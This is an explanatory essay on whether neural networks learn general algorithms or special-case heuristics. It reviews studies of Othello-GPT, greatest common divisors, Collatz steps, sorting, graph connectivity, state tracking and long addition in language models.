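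In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the state, then examined how it generalized to new inputs. A model that has learned the postulated states should usually give the same answer to inputs in the same state and different answers to inputs in different states.

Vafa and colleagues studied a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers followed a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data. They conclude that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics. The experiment is good evidence that it had not learned Newton's law in a reusable form, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits, because Kepler described orbits almost perfectly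 with a few geometric rules and no concept of force.

The test gave a less favourable result for Othello than earlier tests had. On new tasks, models tended to generalise based on which moves were legal next rather than on the board itself, treating two different boards as alike if both allowed the same moves.

This doesn't have to contradict the probes and edits. Othello-GPT's record of the board is most accurate just before the final layer, and the later layers convert it into scores for moves. If further training builds mainly on what is available at the end of the network, the legal moves will be easier to build on than the board. The network can therefore contain an accurate board and use it for its original task without relying on it to learn a new one.

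## Greatest common divisors and the Collatz sequence: learning one class of inputs at a time

Vafa and colleagues showed from behaviour alone that a network's predictions may not fit a single coherent world, but their tests don't identify the rules behind those predictions. In some arithmetic tasks, a network's answers are regular enough that we can infer the rules from them.

One such task is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 60 and 84, the remainders are 24, 12 and 0, so the answer is 12.

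In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million. In each transformer, an encoder read the digits of both numbers and a decoder wrote the digits of their greatest common divisor. The training pairs were always new, drawn from a trillion possible pairs, so the transformers could not memorize them.

The model that read numbers in base 10 answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly, but of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100, it could produce only 13 correctly. It could still score well because small divisors are common. The probability that two random numbers have the greatest common divisor k is about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and 0.6% for 10. A program that always answered 1 would score 61%.

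### A list of divisors in place of Euclid's algorithm

Charton built a second test set with about a thousand pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. The base-10 model gave the same answer to virtually all pairs with the same greatest common divisor. It was right when that divisor was 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 or 100. Otherwise, it gave the largest number on this list that divided both inputs.

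The greatest common divisor of 60 and 84 is 12. The only numbers on the list that divide both are 1, 2 and 4, so a model that follows the rule answers 4. Charton's model gave the same answer for pairs whose greatest common divisor was 12.

The list explains the model's score almost exactly. A model that recognised every product of 2s and 5s, and nothing else, would be right on

(6/π²) × (4/3) × (25/24) ≈ 84.4%

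of random pairs, where the two fractions are the sums of 1/k² over the powers of 2 and the powers of 5. (Charton's appendix gives 88.6%, but its formula combines the two primes incorrectly.)

The numbers on the list are all products of 2s and 5s because 10 is 2 × 5. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. Divisibility by 3 depends on the sum of all the digits, so a network can't determine it from the end of the number. Models that used other bases learned different divisors. A model using base 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5, learned 27 divisors up to 100, while one using base 31 learned only 1 and 31. Model size hardly mattered, as base-10 models with 300,000 and 714 million weights both scored between 83% and 85%.

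With some large bases, a model eventually learned small primes that don't divide the base. A base-1000 model learned the same 13 divisors as the base-10 model, then made no visible progress for about 100 epochs, each with 300,000 new pairs. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. The jump resembles grokking, although the network had no fixed training set to memorize. The large base probably helps because numbers below a million have at most two digits in base 1000, so the network has fewer digits to combine when it tests for divisibility by 3.

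Learning to recognise multiples of 3 adds more than one divisor to the list. Among pairs it had treated alike because both numbers were divisible by 4, the model now distinguishes those that also share a factor of 3, so its answer for 60 and 84 changes from 4 to 12. By epoch 220, the model had added 3, 6, 12, 15, 24, 30, 48, 60 and 75, bringing its total to 22 divisors. Charton compares this process to a sieve and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm.

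### Why the choice of training pairs matters

Charton varied how often each number and each answer appeared in training, and counted how many divisors up to 100 the models learned. In the table, "log-uniform" numbers are spread evenly across lengths, so one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. With log-uniform answers, the frequency of k is proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k².

| Training pairs | Best result in any base | Base 10 |
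|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 38 | 13 |
| Uniform numbers, log-uniform answers | 62 | 14 |
| Log-uniform numbers | 73 | 48 |
| Log-uniform numbers and answers | 91 | 65 |
| Uniform numbers and answers | 99 | 17 |

When Charton drew numbers uniformly up to a million, 90% of them were above 100,000, so the models almost never saw an easy problem such as the GCD of 6 and 9. When he drew them log-uniformly, both numbers were below 100 in 11% of pairs. Charton suggests that the models memorize these easy cases and that this helps them learn harder ones, as multiplication tables help children. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments don't test it directly.

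The effect of changing the answers is easier to explain, because the model trains on far more examples of rare divisors. The greatest common divisor is 50 in about one of every 4,100 random pairs, but in about one of every 260 pairs with log-uniform answers. Log-uniform answers didn't always improve accuracy on random pairs. In base 1000, adding them to log-uniform numbers raised the number of learned divisors from 71 to 91, but accuracy on random pairs fell from 99.1% to 97.9%.

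The models in the last row no longer followed the rule, even though their results look the best. The base-10 model still sorted pairs into classes by their factors of 2 and 5, but its answer for a class changed from one epoch to the next. For pairs that shared neither factor, it mostly answered 1 at epoch 266, 19 at epoch 267 and 73 at epoch 268. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% at epoch 266 to 6% at epoch 267. Models using larger bases learned up to 99 divisors after a long phase in which their answers within a class were spread over many values.

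This failure suggests why the other models seemed to choose the largest divisor on their lists. In the class that contains 60 and 84, the possible greatest common divisors include 4, 12, 28 and 36. In random pairs, 4 is nine times as common as 12, so a network that can't tell these cases apart does best by answering 4. It only has to recognise the class and give the most common answer in that class, so it may never compare divisors to find the largest. When all answers are equally common in training, the class has no best answer and the network's choice becomes unstable.

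### The long Collatz step

A greatest common divisor is often a small number, so a network can do well by choosing from a short list of answers. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) studies a task with millions of possible answers. The task comes from the Collatz sequence, in which an even number n becomes n/2 and an odd number n becomes (3n + 1)/2. Mathematicians conjecture that the sequence reaches 1 from any positive integer.

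The models had to predict the result of several steps at once. Starting from an odd number, the "long Collatz step" applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until the result is odd. From 11, this gives 11 → 17 → 26 → 13. If the first loop runs k times and the second runs k′ times, the answer is

((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

For 11, k is 2 and k′ is 1, so the formula gives (9/4 × 12 − 1)/2 = 13.

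Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million odd numbers up to a trillion. The models for bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy. Most models for odd bases stayed below 80%, including 37% for base 11 and 25% for base 3. Models with the same accuracy tended to succeed on the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 models both scored about 81%, and on 98% of a shared test set they were either both right or both wrong.

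The inputs that a model gets right depend on how they end in binary. At each stage of training, a model was right on more than 95% of the inputs with some endings and on less than 1% of the rest. All the models learned the endings in the same order, and their accuracy rose in steps:

| Accuracy reached | Binary endings added | Loop lengths (k, k′) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 001 | (1, 1) |
| 37.5% | 1011 | (2, 1) |
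| 56% | 1101, 00111 | (1, 2), (3, 1) |
| 72% | 00101, 10011, 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) |

A number's binary ending determines both loop lengths. The first length, k, is the number of 1s at the end, so k is 2 for 11, which is 1011 in binary. Charton and Narayanan proved that the digits before those 1s determine the second length, k′. Each row of the table therefore adds all the inputs with certain loop lengths. Among random odd numbers, a pair of lengths has probability 1/2^(k + k′), so the models learned the common pairs before the rare ones.

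This also explains why even bases work better. The last digit of a number in base 16 determines its last four binary digits, but in an odd base the binary ending depends on every digit. How the odd-base models detect these endings is still unknown. When Charton and Narayanan trained models to convert numbers between bases, almost all failed. The few that succeeded had easier conversions, where one base was a multiple of the other, such as 4 and 8.

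### Errors that follow a rule

A model's mistakes were nearly as predictable as its correct answers. The base-27 model could do up to three halvings when k was 1, up to two when k was 2, and only one when k was 3 or 4. If an input needed more, the model almost always gave the result of the most halvings it had learned for that k.

For example, 53 becomes 80 in the first loop, and four halvings then give 5. The base-27 model's rule halves only three times and gives 10. About 75% of the model's mistakes were of this type, with an answer too large by a power of two. About a quarter of all its answers were even, although every answer in training was odd. This is good evidence that the model was applying a formula with the wrong loop length, and not just imitating typical answers.

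When the first loop was too long, the models usually answered as if k were the longest length they had learned and k′ were 1. In even bases, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the models nearly always gave odd answers. As a result, many of their errors were close to power-of-two errors but did not match them exactly. Together, Charton and Narayanan's rules explain 97% of errors on average.

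Once a model could recognise a new class, it also did the arithmetic for that class almost perfectly. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the model may already have a general template for the formula and only need to learn which loop lengths apply. If so, its method is more unified than a list of unrelated formulas. However, even models that only had to compute the first loop learned its lengths one at a time.

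Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, looked for the cause of such delays in models trained on a single Collatz step, which turns n into n/2 or 3n + 1. In base 8, a linear probe could tell odd from even inputs with 99.7% accuracy after 2,000 training steps, but the model's accuracy was still about 38% and didn't jump until around step 44,000. Gomezjurado then kept a fully trained encoder, reset the decoder to its state at step 2,000 and trained only the decoder. Averaged over three runs, accuracy began to rise immediately.

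Gomezjurado concludes that the encoder learns the useful structure early and that the decoder takes much longer to use it. But the last digit in base 8 shows whether a number is odd, so the probe's success is not surprising. And the second experiment used an encoder from the end of training. To show that the early encoder was good enough, one would have to freeze it at step 2,000 and train a decoder on it.

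### How to tell a long list from a loop

A fairly short list of exact rules can cover almost every Collatz input. The 66 pairs of loop lengths with k + k′ at most 12 cover 99.7% of odd numbers. The base-24 model, which was 99.7% accurate, always failed when k was 11 or more, but only about one odd number in a thousand has such a long first loop. In *Mathematical Discovery*, a talk about this work, Charton says the models learn a series of special cases and not the full algorithm.

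Charton and Narayanan also tried making long first loops more common in training by drawing k from 1 to 16 uniformly or log-uniformly. In odd bases, accuracy fell almost to zero. Results in even bases were mixed, but the base-24 model reached 100% after rounding. This doesn't show that the model had learned a loop, because only one odd number in 65,536 has k above 16, so a test set of 100,000 random odd numbers would contain only one or two of them.

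A better test is to give this model numbers that end in seventeen or more 1s in binary and have a small k′. These numbers are well within the range up to a trillion, but their first loop is longer than any in the model's training set. A model that had learned a general loop would repeat the same step once more, while one that had learned a list would have no entry for 17 and, if the earlier error pattern held, would answer as if k were 16.

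For greatest common divisors (GCDs), a test should vary the shared factor without changing the work that Euclid's algorithm has to do. Consider the pairs 94 and 141 (2 × 47 and 3 × 47) and 118 and 177 (2 × 59 and 3 × 59). Euclid's algorithm needs two divisions for each pair, with the same quotients. The best models learned 91 divisors, including every prime up to 53 but none of the larger primes below 100, so their rule gives 47 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Larger multiples of 47 and 59 would make a fairer test, because a model might have memorized small pairs. A shortage of training examples is a poor explanation for failing on 59, since a thousand epochs with log-uniformly distributed GCDs include nearly a million pairs whose GCD is 59.

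Charton and Narayanan point out that ordinary computer programs also have limits, such as a maximum size for whole numbers. Failing on long loops therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a general algorithm. But the base-27 model's limit on halving depended on the first loop. It could halve up to three times after one step of that loop, but only once after three steps. A general halving loop with a fixed limit would stop at the same point however the even number had arisen, so the pattern fits a network that recognises a few binary endings much better.

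Gomezjurado also left long calculations out of training for the single Collatz step, removing odd numbers whose calculation carried across more than two digits. The model remained 99.9% accurate on even numbers, but its accuracy on odd numbers stalled at 38.3%. It did not learn the ordinary rule for carrying, which works for any number of digits, even though the remaining examples were consistent with that rule.

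## Sorting, connectivity and state tracking: what tips training one way or the other

When a network learns special cases instead of a general rule, it is hard to tell why from that network alone. The task may favour special cases, the network may be unable to run the general rule, or its starting weights may have led training towards the special cases. Researchers can separate these causes in tasks where the same type of network sometimes learns one solution and sometimes another, because they can change one condition at a time.

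### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Gatmiry and colleagues trained small transformers to sort. Each input was sixteen different whole numbers from a range such as 1 to 256, in random order. Each network wrote the numbers from smallest to largest, one at a time. To continue after 41, for example, it had to find the smallest number in the input above 41. One attention layer is enough to sort this way, but the networks had two, with one attention head in each.

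The researchers took networks that sorted sixteen numbers perfectly, removed the second attention layer and measured accuracy again. Some networks still sorted every sequence, while the others sorted almost none. Removing the first attention layer made all of them fail. Every network had trained on the same examples in the same order, so the difference came from their random starting weights.

Gatmiry and colleagues call a network "single-stage" if it doesn't need the second attention layer and "two-stage" if it does. Only the two-stage networks remained almost perfect on sequences longer than sixteen.

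In a single-stage network, the attention head usually gives most weight to the correct next number, but it also gives some to slightly larger ones. The later parts of the network seem to pick the correct number out of this mixture. At the training length, the head gave noticeable weight to about 3.6 numbers on average, compared with about 1.5 for each attention layer in a two-stage network. The mixture is presumably harder to separate when the numbers are close together.

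The extreme case is a run of consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56 in random order. Single-stage networks can't sort these runs even at the length they trained on. Such inputs hardly ever appear in training, because if K numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

average gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for 16 numbers, 4 for 64 and 2 for 128. A sequence of 256 numbers must contain the whole range, so every gap is 1. Longer sequences therefore have mostly small gaps, which are rare at the training length.

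Two-stage networks do better because their first attention layer can handle small gaps between one number and the next, while their second handles large ones. Without the second layer they can't sort a random sequence, but most still predict the next number perfectly when it is exactly one higher than the current number. To confirm this, the researchers forced one layer at a time to attend to a wrong number and checked whether the network then wrote that number. When the correct next number was 20 higher, redirecting the second layer almost always made the network write the wrong number, while redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the answer almost never did.

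At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to set a rough upper limit on where the second layer attends. If the current number is 41 and the first layer attends to 60, the second layer attends mainly to numbers between 41 and 60. When the researchers moved the first layer's target, the second layer's attention moved with it and usually stayed below the target.

Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which solution emerged by changing the initialization scale, which sets the typical size of a network's small, random starting weights. With a scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26% of networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. They suggest that the layer with larger starting weights gets larger updates and develops first. If the first layer solves the task before the second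 becomes useful, training can reduce the error little further by using the second.

### Finding a minimum, where the simpler solution wins

In sorting, the solution that uses fewer layers generalises worse, although people often expect simpler solutions to generalise better. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of sixteen numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some networks again used one attention layer and some used both, but this time those that used one did better on longer sequences.

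The two solutions fail on different inputs. The two-stage networks get worse when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often in long sequences. The single-stage networks have more trouble with duplicates. An attention head's weights are proportional to the exponentials of its scores, so if the minimum has score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂, the minimum outweighs all the copies together only when

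a₁ − a₂ > log n

For eight copies, the minimum's score must be more than 2.1 higher. The researchers suggest that a second layer helps create this lead. But with 4,096 possible values, a particular number is unlikely to appear many times unless the sequence is very long, which may be why this weakness does little harm to the single-stage networks.

A third task was to pay an amount by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to handle larger sets of coins better, but the correlation was weaker and the networks didn't divide as clearly into two types. The number of layers a solution uses is therefore a poor guide to how well it generalises, even among closely related tasks.

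### Finding paths in a graph

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to decide whether each pair of nodes in a graph is connected.

The exact way to tell whether two nodes are connected is to follow edges outwards from one of them until they reach no new nodes. A simpler heuristic is to count each node's neighbours. In a random graph, nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large piece, so two such nodes are probably connected. The heuristic fails on a graph made of two large, separate groups in which every node is joined to all the others in its group, because every node has many neighbours but no path links the groups.

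Two-layer transformers trained on a billion random 20-node graphs got almost every new random graph completely right. But they got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate, fully connected groups of ten, and adding layers didn't help.

Ye and colleagues studied a simplified transformer to find out whether the architecture was at fault. It has no MLP blocks, and each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of summing the two. The input is a pair of matrices, [I, A], with a row for each node. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A has a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and for each node paired with itself. The entries of A² count the two-step walks between nodes, and those of A³ the three-step walks, where staying in place counts as a step.

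With the simplest choice of weights, a layer multiplies its input h by its own transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged), multiplies the result by h again and divides by the number of nodes n. For h = [I, A], this gives

(1/n)(h hᵀ)h = (1/n)[I + A², A + A³]

The network's output is the sum of all the tables it now has:

scores = I + A + (1/n)(I + A + A² + A³)

A positive score means "connected". Take five nodes in a line, 1–2–3–4–5. Starting from node 1, the counts and scores are as follows:

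| | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 | To node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-step walks (A²) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-step walks (A³) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

One layer therefore correctly identifies connections between nodes up to three steps apart, but it wrongly classifies nodes 1 and 5 as unconnected. A second layer would start with a table containing A³ and multiply three copies together to get A⁹, so each layer triples the maximum distance. With L layers, the network is right about every graph whose diameter (the length of the longest shortest path between connected nodes) is at most 3ᴸ.

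Ye and colleagues also proved that other weights can't extend this limit, provided that no weight is negative and the graph has enough nodes. If the weights link two nodes in separate pieces of some graph, one can build a graph that contains both the parts responsible for this mistake and a chain of length 3ᴸ + 1, and the network still makes the mistake. If the weights never link separate pieces, information can travel only along edges. Its reach at most triples in each layer, so the network can't connect the two ends of the chain.

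Trained networks had the predicted limits even though nothing prevented negative weights. Two-layer networks were reliable up to distance 9, as were ordinary two-layer transformers, and three-layer networks were reliable up to distance 27. A chain of ten nodes has no path longer than nine steps, so the networks that failed on two such chains could have learned to solve them.

### Why examples beyond the limit favour counting neighbours

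If a simplified network treats all nodes alike, regardless of their numbering, its weights split into a local part and a global part. The local part passes information only between nodes that share neighbours, which produces the powers of A in the example. The global part scores each pair of nodes by multiplying their numbers of neighbours, regardless of where the edges lead.

Suppose a one-layer network trains on the line of five nodes. The correct answer for nodes 1 and 5 is "connected", but the local part gives them a score of 0 however large its weights are. Only the global part can raise that score, so training strengthens it. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the global part, because it also raises the scores of pairs of nodes in separate pieces. The global part stays if the training data contain many connected graphs beyond the network's limit, but training removes it if such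 graphs are rare enough.

Ye and colleagues tested this by training only on graphs within the limit. In a one-layer network, the local part's share of the sum of squared weights rose to nearly 100%. Ordinary two-layer transformers also learned to solve the two chains when they trained on graphs with a diameter of at most 9. A one-layer network still solved the test chains when a small share of its training graphs was beyond the limit.

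This remedy requires researchers to know the network's limit and measure how hard each example is, which is easy for graphs but much harder for ordinary text. The restored algorithm still has a limit. A two-layer network that uses only the local part will classify the two ends of an eleven-node chain as unconnected, while one that counts neighbours may classify them correctly. Counting neighbours is thus a reasonable way to handle examples that the network can't solve exactly, but it causes errors on examples that it could.

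The connectivity results are relevant to the objection that Othello-GPT had too few layers to replay a game move by move. They show one way that having too few layers could produce heuristics, even on inputs that an exact method could handle.

### Shortcuts through a sequence of changes

Following an Othello board is an example of state tracking, in which each input changes a state and the network must know the result. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied tasks with a finite set of states and a fixed rule

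qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where qₜ is the state after input number t, σₜ is that input, and δ is the rule for updating the state. The obvious method applies δ once for each input, which, as in Othello, would take a transformer about as many layers as there are inputs. Liu and colleagues call a solution a "shortcut" if the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. To exclude giant lookup tables, they looked for shortcuts that don't need an enormously wide network.

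Such a shortcut always exists, because a network can combine the updates before computing the state, a method called an associative scan. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two again and the last two again. Step by step, the order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The first pair of swaps moves the first cup to the end, and so does the second pair. A network can compute the effect of each pair in one round and combine the two effects in the next, which also gives CAB. Each round halves the number of updates, so a hundred updates take seven rounds.

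For many tasks, the number of layers needn't grow with the sequence length. One layer can track parity (whether a switch has been flipped an odd or even number of times), because attention can count the flips and an MLP block can turn the count into odd or even. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for any task made up of counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. Tracking arbitrary shuffles of five objects is not such a task, and it needs more layers as the sequence grows, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different are the same.

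The researchers then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every task, the best of 20 networks exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable. The researchers do not claim the networks use the exact methods in their proofs, although some attention heads matched them.

These shortcuts were brittle. The parity networks had trained on sequences in which each input was a flip with probability one half, and their accuracy fell when flips became more or less common, probably because the MLP block learns separately whether each count is odd or even. Fewer than one in a billion random training sequences contain 80 or more flips, and the networks trained on at most a million sequences, so they had no chance to learn those counts. If so, their overall method is correct, but one step relies on a lookup table with missing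 entries. Their accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which update a state after every input, remained perfect in both tests, as did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out intermediate states.

### Tracking shuffles with and without parity

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track a set of objects through a series of shuffles. Across sizes, architectures and kinds of pretraining, each model learned one of two mechanisms. One resembles an associative scan, and the other uses parity to rule out some answers before refining the result with an associative scan.

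Parity helps because any shuffle is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps. Three cups have six possible orders. After an even number of swaps, only ABC, BCA and CAB are possible, while an odd number leaves BAC, ACB and CBA. The earlier example has four swaps, which narrows the answer to the first three orders, including CAB. For five objects, parity reduces 120 possible orders to 60.

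The models that used only the scan tended to generalise better and learned faster. Li and colleagues could steer models towards either mechanism by first training them on another task that encouraged or suppressed the parity heuristic. Liu and colleagues' results suggest one reason parity might be a weakness. If a model finds parity by counting swaps, a longer sequence can produce a count it has never seen. If the model then gets parity wrong, it rules out the correct answer.

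Neither mechanism necessarily describes what language models do with ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on descriptions of objects moving between boxes. A model that updated the whole scene as it read would have a record of every box's contents, whichever box the question was about. The study used probes to look for such a record. It concluded that the models collect the relevant information at the last token, once it is clear which box the question concerns, rather than building up the scene step by step, either along the text or through the layers.

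This approach also has limits in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models, including closed frontier ones, on four levels of difficulty. At the first level, each variable gets a value once. At the second, a later value can replace it. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as in flipping a switch. None of the models was robust even at the third level.

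### How starting weights, depth and rare inputs combine

In the sorting experiments, starting weights could decide the outcome only because the network could learn either solution. The range of numbers and the width of the network changed the odds. When Gatmiry and colleagues used numbers up to 64, nearly all networks became single-stage, but with numbers up to 512, most became two-stage. Widening the networks had the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, all networks with vectors of 32 entries became two-stage, and none with vectors of 80 did. Extra width therefore made the single-stage solution, which fails on long sequences, more likely, apparently because one layer could then handle the training examples alone.

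In connectivity, depth sets a hard limit on the paths that a network can follow. In sorting, a second layer helped, but every network with two heads per layer generalised to longer sequences, even those with only one layer. The sorting networks' weakness thus comes from relying on a single attention head for the whole task, and the contrast between single-stage and two-stage networks may not carry over to larger transformers with many heads.

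The training data also determine which mistakes training can correct. Single-stage networks trained on 64 numbers at a time, still drawn from 1 to 256, could sort consecutive integers because small gaps were now common. But large gaps had become rare, and the largest gap the networks could handle shrank as the training sequences grew longer. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks for connectivity only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2, the networks did not learn to follow paths of length 3, although their architecture allowed it.

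But networks don't always fail on inputs that are rare in training. For networks trained on 32 numbers at a time, the chance that a training example consisted entirely of consecutive integers was about 10⁻³⁹. Two-stage networks still sorted such sequences perfectly, while single-stage networks predicted only 89% of the numbers correctly, too few to sort all 32 reliably. Neither type had been trained on these sequences, so success depended on the method it had learned for common inputs.

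## Adding long numbers: where competence on short inputs ends

Column addition works the same way for numbers of any length, so a language model that had learned it should be able to add fifty-digit numbers as well as three-digit ones. Long sums therefore help show how a model gets short ones right.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on addition. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model to add each pair and write only the answer. They marked generously, ignoring commas and accepting any response that contained the correct sum.

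Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. A model sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the results describe that generation.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

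In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right by one or more digits. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer that begins 567900 counts as a misalignment. The researchers checked shifts of up to ten places in either direction and required the first six digits of the answer to match those of a shifted sum. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

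A close carry is a column whose total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10, just below or exactly at the point where a carry becomes necessary. In 11 + 19, the units total 10, and a model that fails to carry gives an answer in the twenties instead of 30. In 10 + 19, the units total 9, and a model that carries anyway gives an answer in the thirties instead of 29. Bie and colleagues classified each wrong answer by its leftmost wrong digit.

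Together, the two types account for most of every model's mistakes:

| Developer | Model | Misalignment or close-carry errors, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |

Most of Claude's mistakes were close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

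GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining digits in a shorter token at the end. It splits 123456789 into 123, 456 and 789, but 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78. In the shorter number, the groups don't correspond to millions, thousands and units. The token 456 stands for 45,600 there, which can't be determined from the token alone.

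Other models also seem to misalign numbers by whole tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize each digit separately, most often shifted by one. But these one-digit models made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens may help, and the problem may be that tokens vary in length.

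Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. It usually added the numbers with a short Python script and was far more accurate. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Running code is a sensible way to get sums right, but Python then carries out the addition algorithm instead of the network.

### Whether a wrong carry means there is no procedure

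Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so 19% of columns are close carries when nothing is carried in. When a 1 is carried in, the close carries are the pairs that add up to 8 or 9, which is again 19%. Adding two random 50-digit numbers therefore involves about 9.5 close carries on average.

Bie and colleagues suppose that a model mishandles each close carry with the same probability p, independently of the others. If a sum has n of them, the chance of getting them all right is

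(1 − p)ⁿ

With an illustrative error rate of 2%, this gives 0.98^9.5, or about 83%, for 50 digits. The same rate gives 98% for five digits and 68% for a hundred. A model could therefore look competent on short sums and unreliable on long ones even though it does the same thing in every column.

To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries. These sums are typically about 75 digits long. The researchers set p to match each model's overall error rate on these sums, then predicted how many close carries the model would handle correctly before its first mistake. The predictions often nearly matched the results, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

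These are the errors we would expect if the model ran a real procedure unreliably, like a person who adds column by column and occasionally slips. The misalignment errors fit this too. With a shift of one place, an answer counts as a misalignment only if the model has correctly added five columns of wrongly paired digits, so it can evidently add columns but has trouble pairing the right digits.

However, the independence of the errors is weaker evidence for random slips than it seems. The digits in these sums are random, so a faulty rule that depended only on nearby digits would also fail at random places. One could tell the two apart by putting the same few columns into many different sums. Random slips would cause errors in those columns only some of the time, whereas a faulty rule would cause them every time.

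The models made carrying errors much more often when a column added up to 9 or 10 than when it added up to something else. A person who forgets to carry can forget just as easily when a column adds up to 17. The pattern suggests that the models estimate whether a column reaches 10 and make mistakes when the sum is close to 10. Alternatively, they may not use digits far enough to the right to determine whether the column reaches 10.

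### Writing the first digit first

People using the schoolbook method start with the units, but a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first. To get that digit right, it must account for every carry that affects it before writing anything. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the tens. The tens then add up to 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds, so the answer is 402 and begins with 4 instead of 3.

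Whether a column receives a carry depends on the first column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9. Only one column in ten adds up to 9, so looking one column ahead is enough 90% of the time, two columns 99% and three 99.9%. A model with a short lookahead can therefore do very well in training, because few of the sums require a longer one.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that language models predict the carry from only the next column of digits, and guess when that column adds up to 9. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both write one digit per token. When the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, linear probes could read the last digit with less than 24% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and the middle digit noticeably better.

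The researchers then made five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carrying. The table gives the accuracy of the first digit.

| Pattern | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens below 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry, but tens don't | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens above 9 | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry from units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |
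| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |

The models failed on the sums where one-digit lookahead predicts failure, but less often than it predicts. Guessing would be right only half the time in the last two rows, so both models must use some information about the units. The researchers estimate that the rule would get 97.4% of first digits right overall, close to the models' actual scores, but this is too high because it treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With random digits, the rule would get 95% right, while Gemma scored 97–98%. One-digit lookahead therefore predicts which sums cause trouble better than it describes everything the models do.

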